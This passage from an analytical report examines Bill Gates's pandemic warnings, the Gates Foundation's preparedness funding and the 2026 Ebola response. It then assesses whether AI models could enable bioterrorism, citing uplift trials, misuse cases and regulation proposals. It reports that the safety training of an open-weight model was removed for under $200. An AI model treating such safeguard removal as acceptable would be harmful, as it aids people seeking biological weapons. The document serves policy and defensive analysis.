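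The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the target as "not yet achievable in many areas". The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, the temporary body that tracks the mission, published it in January. Research funding fell again in the 2024 financial year. In 2025 the United States closed a network of centres for discovering antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines. Treatments are in the worst position, with few candidates reaching mid-stage trials. Vaccines have the most money, but it comes from a few funders. But a new coalition for developing treatments was ready to start work, and nine African drug regulators had reached a standard that WHO recognises.

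Developers also need quick access to virus samples. WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, cannot take effect until they agree on how to share samples and the resulting benefits. Countries were still deadlocked in October 2026, as Sassmannshausen reported in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (2026).

The world missed the 100-day vaccine target in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. The hundredth day after the Congolese declaration was 23 August. Four days later, CEPI added a fifth vaccine candidate, which had not yet reached human trials (CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026)). By 13 September there were more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, and still no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*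 (2026). Scientists had identified the cause, Bundibugyo virus, in 2007, and vaccines against a closely related Ebola virus were already on the market. CEPI's founders had this sort of commercially unattractive disease in mind.

CEPI says in its defence that it has never had the money to cover every threat. In 2022 it sought $3.5 billion, but its fundraising conference raised less than half (Devex, *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*). It needs $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031 and had $1.1 billion of that in February 2026, including money carried over from the Gates Foundation and Wellcome (Ravelo, 2026, *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*). In September, CEPI (2026) announced $106 million from Norway and up to $134 million from Britain.

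### Did the warning shape the giving?

If Gates's 2015 argument had guided the foundation, its grants should resemble the five things he asked for.

| Request in the talk | What the foundation funded |
|---|---|
| Strong health systems in poor countries | Some primary health care, laboratories and disease surveillance |
| A medical reserve corps | No corps, but some of the design work for GHEC |
| Medics paired with the military | Nothing among the preparedness grants it describes |
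| Germ games | Event 201 |
| Research on vaccines and tests | CEPI and much of the COVID-19 money |

Only research received large sums, and the foundation had been paying for vaccine research since long before the talk. The two requests that were new to global health, the reserve corps and the military partnership, received the least. The foundation argues that philanthropy is best at testing ideas that might not otherwise get tried, and Gates could say that the corps and the partnership are jobs for governments. In that case, the talk was mainly a message to governments and is little evidence of his foundation's priorities.

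The timing also suggests that Ebola prompted both the talk and the grants. Scott Dowell had been leading the foundation's work on global health security since about 2013. In September 2014, six months before the talk, the foundation committed $50 million to fighting Ebola. The epidemic moved other donors too, and Norway, Germany, Japan and Wellcome put money into CEPI at or near its start.

Much of the money also went to work the foundation would probably have funded anyway. Its budget line for "Pneumonia", reported until 2022, became "Pneumonia & Pandemic Preparedness" in its *Annual Report 2023*. A typical grant under the new name, listed on the foundation's *World Health Organization* (2024) page, gave WHO $3.3 million to collect data on RSV, a common virus that can be deadly for babies. In September 2019 the foundation agreed to buy $55 million of shares in BioNTech to fund work on HIV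 and tuberculosis, so the purchase is weak evidence of foresight about a pandemic. Health workers did benefit from the overlap between the foundation's usual work and pandemic response. When COVID-19 arrived, the polio eradication programme, which the foundation had funded for years, used its staff to find cases and inform the public.

Still, the foundation paid for CEPI and Event 201 before COVID-19, when few donors were interested, and neither had much to do with its usual diseases. The most reasonable reading is that Ebola persuaded Gates and his staff that a pandemic was a serious danger, and that the foundation therefore added a modest new programme without changing its main priorities.

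### Preparedness in the foundation's budget

The budget since COVID-19 supports that reading. Spending on pneumonia and preparedness fell from $171 million in 2023 to $162 million in 2024 (*Annual Report 2024*) and $148 million in 2025, while the foundation's total spending grew. The 2025 figure was under 2 per cent of that year's $8.47 billion total (Gates Foundation, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Polio received $749 million, and schools in the United States $285 million. The pneumonia and preparedness figure is an imperfect measure, since it includes ordinary pneumonia work and leaves out surveillance and vaccine grants made by other teams. But the gap is wide on other measures too. The foundation gave Gavi $1.55 billion for 2016 to 2020, more than fifteen times its first five-year pledge to CEPI.

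A small share need not mean that Gates doubted his own warning. Suppose a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 kills 15 million people and comes once every 50 years. That averages 300,000 deaths a year, about half the number that malaria causes. In 2025 the foundation spent $321 million on malaria, so a budget of $148 million for preparedness would be roughly in proportion. But much of the $148 million goes to pneumonia, and the comparison assumes that a dollar prevents as many deaths in either field. Nobody knows whether that is true, though people running a malaria programme can at least count its results every year.

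Pandemics are not prominent in the foundation's plans for its last two decades. It set its annual budget at $9 billion and will close in 2045, after spending $200 billion (Gates Foundation, 2026). Its three goals are to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, to free the next generation from deadly infectious diseases, and to lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. The second could include pandemics, but Edgecliffe-Johnson's *How the Gates Foundation’s CEO plans to shape its last 20 years* describes it as eradicating polio and malaria and making tuberculosis and HIV manageable. A pandemic would threaten all three goals. In his 2026 letter, the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, wrote that COVID-19 had shown how fragile such gains could be (Gates Foundation, 2026).

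### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long complained that the foundation prefers products to health systems. The 2025 figures partly support them: $189 million for vaccine development and $474 million for immunisation, against $72 million for primary health care. The foundation replies that many of its disease grants also strengthen laboratories and clinics. There is also a practical case for funding products, because the foundation is due to close and a new vaccine remains useful after the funding stops, while a nurse needs a salary every year. But relying on products is a weakness when an outbreak has no vaccine. In its 2026 Ebola announcement, the foundation named rapid detection, public health measures and protecting health workers as the immediate priority.

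Private influence is a more serious concern, because the foundation is one of WHO's largest funders. The foundation responds that WHO is accountable only to its 194 member states, and that the foundation pays only for work those states have authorised. But it adds that the work must also match its own priorities, which is what critics object to. Member states approve far more work than they fund, so a large donor can decide which parts are carried out. Governments could reduce this influence by giving WHO more money without conditions, but the American withdrawal has increased it.

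The foundation also influenced the COVID-19 response. Oxford had planned to let many manufacturers make its vaccine, but it gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights. Gates said in 2020 that the foundation had urged the university to team up with a large company. Supporters of the deal can point out that a university could not run worldwide trials and production, and that AstraZeneca licensed Serum to supply poorer countries. Critics wanted the patents opened to everyone. The foundation came to support a narrow waiver of patent rights during the pandemic, but argued that a waiver alone would not produce enough safe vaccine.

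The clearest failure was COVAX, the scheme that CEPI, Gavi and WHO set up to share COVID-19 vaccines between rich and poor countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion, and about three billion people were still waiting for a first dose. ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail* blames rich countries, which outbid the scheme they were funding, and India, which stopped Serum's exports when its own epidemic worsened in 2021. The foundation had relied on contracts that require companies to sell at affordable prices, but the contracts could not stop governments from keeping doses at home. COVAX eventually delivered nearly two billion doses, many after the period when they would have saved the most lives.

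## Deliberate pandemics and AI: how the warning changed

In the 2015 talk, Gates mentioned bioterrorism once, as another possible source of a virus that people spread before they feel ill. By January 2026 he thought AI had made bioterrorism a greater danger than a natural pandemic. He had argued against pausing AI development in 2023, but in December 2026 he asked Congress to restrict the most powerful models.

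### Before 2026

Gates gave the subject more attention in his 2017 speech to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He warned that the next epidemic could begin on the computer screen of a terrorist who wanted to recreate smallpox or make a deadlier flu. He said that a fast-moving airborne pathogen, whether it came from nature or from a terrorist, could kill more than 30 million people in under a year. Most of the preparations for natural and deliberate epidemics, he said, were the same.

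Before the conference, Gates told the Telegraph that bioterrorism "would be the largest of all" epidemics, according to VICE. He reasoned that people no longer had immunity to smallpox and that there were "no real preparations" for its return. The second point was wrong about the United States, which had stockpiled enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. In the speech itself, Gates did not claim that an attack would be worse than a natural pandemic.

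In a November 2021 interview, transcribed in Grabien's *Bill Gates Warns of ‘Bioterrorist Smallpox’ Pandemic*, Gates suggested a germ game in which a terrorist takes smallpox to ten airports. His 2022 book offers a single plan for pandemics, "whether natural or man-made", in the words of a Library Journal review.

AI was not yet part of this warning. In July 2023, Gates mentioned "bioterror attacks" in only one sentence of *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He argued that a pause in AI development would not stop people who wanted to design such attacks, so defenders should not stop either. In *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, Henshall (2023) counted five main risks in the post, none of them biological, ranging from deepfakes to students who no longer learn to write.

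### The 2026 argument

Gates wrote in his January 2026 annual letter that a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic" (Fortune, 2026). That autumn he repeated the warning every few weeks. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September, he said AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths". Two days later, on Ezra Klein's podcast, he said it could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions (Osmonbekov's *'A billion deaths'* (2026) quotes both interviews). At a Financial Times summit on 4 November, he said a biological incident involving AI could do far more damage than COVID-19. At an Axios summit in early December, he spoke about cyberattacks and said he hoped such incidents would make the United States "wake up". A day later he published *My open letter to Congress about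 AI*.

His argument has four premises:

1. AI gives small groups the power to design new pathogens, which only states used to have.
2. Models became capable of this in early 2026.
3. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, run and alter.
4. Companies cannot regulate themselves, so governments must do it.

The death tolls are much higher than those Gates used before. A billion deaths would be about 12 per cent of the world's population, whereas the 1918 flu killed 3 to 6 per cent by the estimate he gave in Munich. The 30 million in his earlier warnings came from a simulation, while the billion is a judgement about what is possible, given without a probability.

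Gates could be right that an attack is the greater risk even if one is very unlikely. If pandemics like COVID-19 happen once every 50 years, they kill an average of about 300,000 people a year. An attack that killed a billion people would match that average if it happened about once every 3,300 years, and one that killed 100 million would match it if it happened about once every 330 years. But no bioterrorist has ever killed more than a handful of people, and nobody has a good way to tell whether the annual risk of an attack on that scale is one in 300 or one in 30,000.

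### How much models help

This power was not entirely limited to states. By 2011 university researchers had altered flu viruses in ways that alarmed governments. Small groups without that expertise have fared badly, though. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks failed. The question for Gates's argument is whether AI could supply what such a group lacked.

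AI models already beat specialists on written tests in 2025. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists with internet access scored 22 per cent on questions chosen to fit their expertise, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent.

Models also help people to plan. Anthropic described one trial in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, compared with 63 per cent for those who also had the model. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a serious risk.

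The results for laboratory work are much less striking. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants attempted tasks like those involved in producing a virus; some could use AI models and the rest only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

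These trials show that a high score on a virology test is poor evidence that a model can make a novice competent at lab work. They cannot refute Gates, because they used models from 2025 and he dates the change to early 2026.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) makes a similar distinction. He agrees with Gates that AI crossed a threshold, but notes that this threshold concerns design. A person with a design still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and in Panjabi's view AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". He wants governments to agree in advance on what would show that the barriers were weakening, such as proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. A trial like Active Site's could provide this proof, and researchers would need to repeat it with each generation of models.

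In his letter, Gates cited real cases. *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic disclosed five instances of people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. One person was a researcher who worked for weeks on how avian flu adapts to mammals. Another concealed their identity while working on toxins for a national programme. Anthropic banned the accounts. The cases show that people with dangerous aims or interests do turn to AI, but these two only weakly support the claim about small groups, since one involved a trained researcher and the other a state.

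The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Gates made to Klein. AI models are useful to people who already have training and a laboratory, which increases the number who could attempt an attack. The public trials do not show that a small group without those advantages could kill hundreds of millions.

### Open models and self-regulation

Gates's claim about safeguards is better supported. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can refuse requests, keep records and ban users, which is how Anthropic was able to close the five accounts. It can't do any of this once people have the model's files on their own computers. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues reported spending less than $200 to undo the safety training of the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released openly.

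Developers can partly address this risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that small models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. But the models could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, as an attacker could do with scientific papers.

Defenders of open models point out that they let universities and poorer countries do research without depending on a few American companies, and let outsiders inspect how the models work. Bolt (2026) argues in *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* that a competitive, free AI market is the best defence. That argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. A defender with a good model can find a software flaw and release a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop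 and then has to reach billions of people.

Klein told Gates that President Trump and his adviser David Sacks think product liability and companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe, and asked him about that view. Gates called relying on self-regulation "just insane", according to Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*. He pointed out that drugs, aircraft and cars must meet safety rules. In an October interview for the Decoder podcast, which the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 translated in *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), he added that liability law is useless when nobody can trace the attacker. He also argued that no company can slow down alone while it has competitors.

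The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in the autumn of 2026 partly supports his view. It calls for independent assessments and board oversight, but Panjabi notes that it largely lets companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Gates also has an interest in the outcome. Henshall noted in 2023 that Gates still owned a stake in Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors. Limits on open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones. That is a reason to examine his proposals closely, though they would also bind those companies.

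### What Gates wants governments to do

Gates told Klein that open models could remain free and customisable, provided that they ran on platforms where governments could check that the safeguards were still in place. In the letter, he limited this condition to models above a certain level of capability. *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* (Fried, 2026) reports that he wants Congress to prohibit companies from releasing "sufficiently powerful" models in forms that let people remove the safeguards. He also wants developers to share safety evaluations with the government before release. These would cover biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (The News International, 2026).

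The threshold is the hardest part to design. If Congress set it by test scores, the 2025 results suggest that many models would cross it before they were much use to a novice in a laboratory. If Congress waited for laboratory trials, which take months, a company could release a dangerous model in the meantime. The rule would also not affect files people had already downloaded, and an American law could not stop a foreign company from publishing new ones. Gates called for cooperation with China on biological risks, with progress by the 2027 G7 summit.

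A powerful model that runs only on approved platforms would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, so his compromise would require defenders of open weights to give up more than it first appears. Monitoring also hinders legitimate users. Gates complained to Klein that Anthropic had set the filters on two of its models too high, so that people asking about cancer ended up with a weaker model. On *Meet the Press*, he said he wished it were easier to tell someone designing a drug from someone designing a weapon (Reyes, *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns*, 2026).

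His other main proposal is better detection. At the Financial Times summit he called for large-scale monitoring of air, sewage and blood, according to 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026), a Chinese report. In the letter he asked for stronger biological defences and an early warning system that uses AI. Stan's *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (2026) lists all seven of his requests. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one virus at a time, so they can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. This would also help in natural outbreaks, such as the 2026 Ebola epidemic, which early tests missed. However, monitoring gives a warning only after people are infected, and somebody still has to act on it.

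### Which of the earlier plans would work against an attack

Gates said in Munich that most preparations for natural outbreaks also help against attacks, and he is right about treating the sick. Hospitals, diagnostic tests, protective equipment and methods for making vaccines quickly are as useful after an attack as in a natural outbreak. Germ games are also useful for both, and some, such as Dark Winter, have simulated attacks.

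A deliberate attack could be harder for GERM to contain than a natural outbreak. The team would try to stop an outbreak close to where it began, ideally with many members from countries where natural outbreaks are most likely. An attacker could strike somewhere else, or in several cities at once, as in Gates's example of the ten airports. A terrorist might also attack again after health workers had stopped the first outbreak. The team's best contribution would then be to slow the spread while others developed a vaccine, and existing vaccines might not work against an altered pathogen.

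Gates's five requests in 2015 and GERM's six steps also did not include preventing an attack or finding out who was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its plan for American biodefence, with chapters on prevention and on identifying attackers as a way to deter them. Companies that make DNA can help prevent attacks by screening their orders. Panjabi wants to expand this screening, but a bipartisan Senate bill on it did not advance between January and October 2026. Investigating an attack could hinder the medical response, because scientists need to share the virus's genome at once and police may want to keep evidence secret.

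### The foundation's grants

None of the Gates Foundation's main preparedness grants was specifically for engineered pathogens. The foundation has supported work on them indirectly, by helping to pay for the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scored countries partly on their controls over dangerous pathogens, and as a major funder of CEPI, whose current appeal mentions risks from AI. The foundation has also promised $1 billion for AI in health, education and farming over two years, according to *比尔·盖茨最新专访* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Vatican News. Its work on vaccines and disease surveillance would help after an attack, but Gates has left prevention to governments, as he did with GERM.
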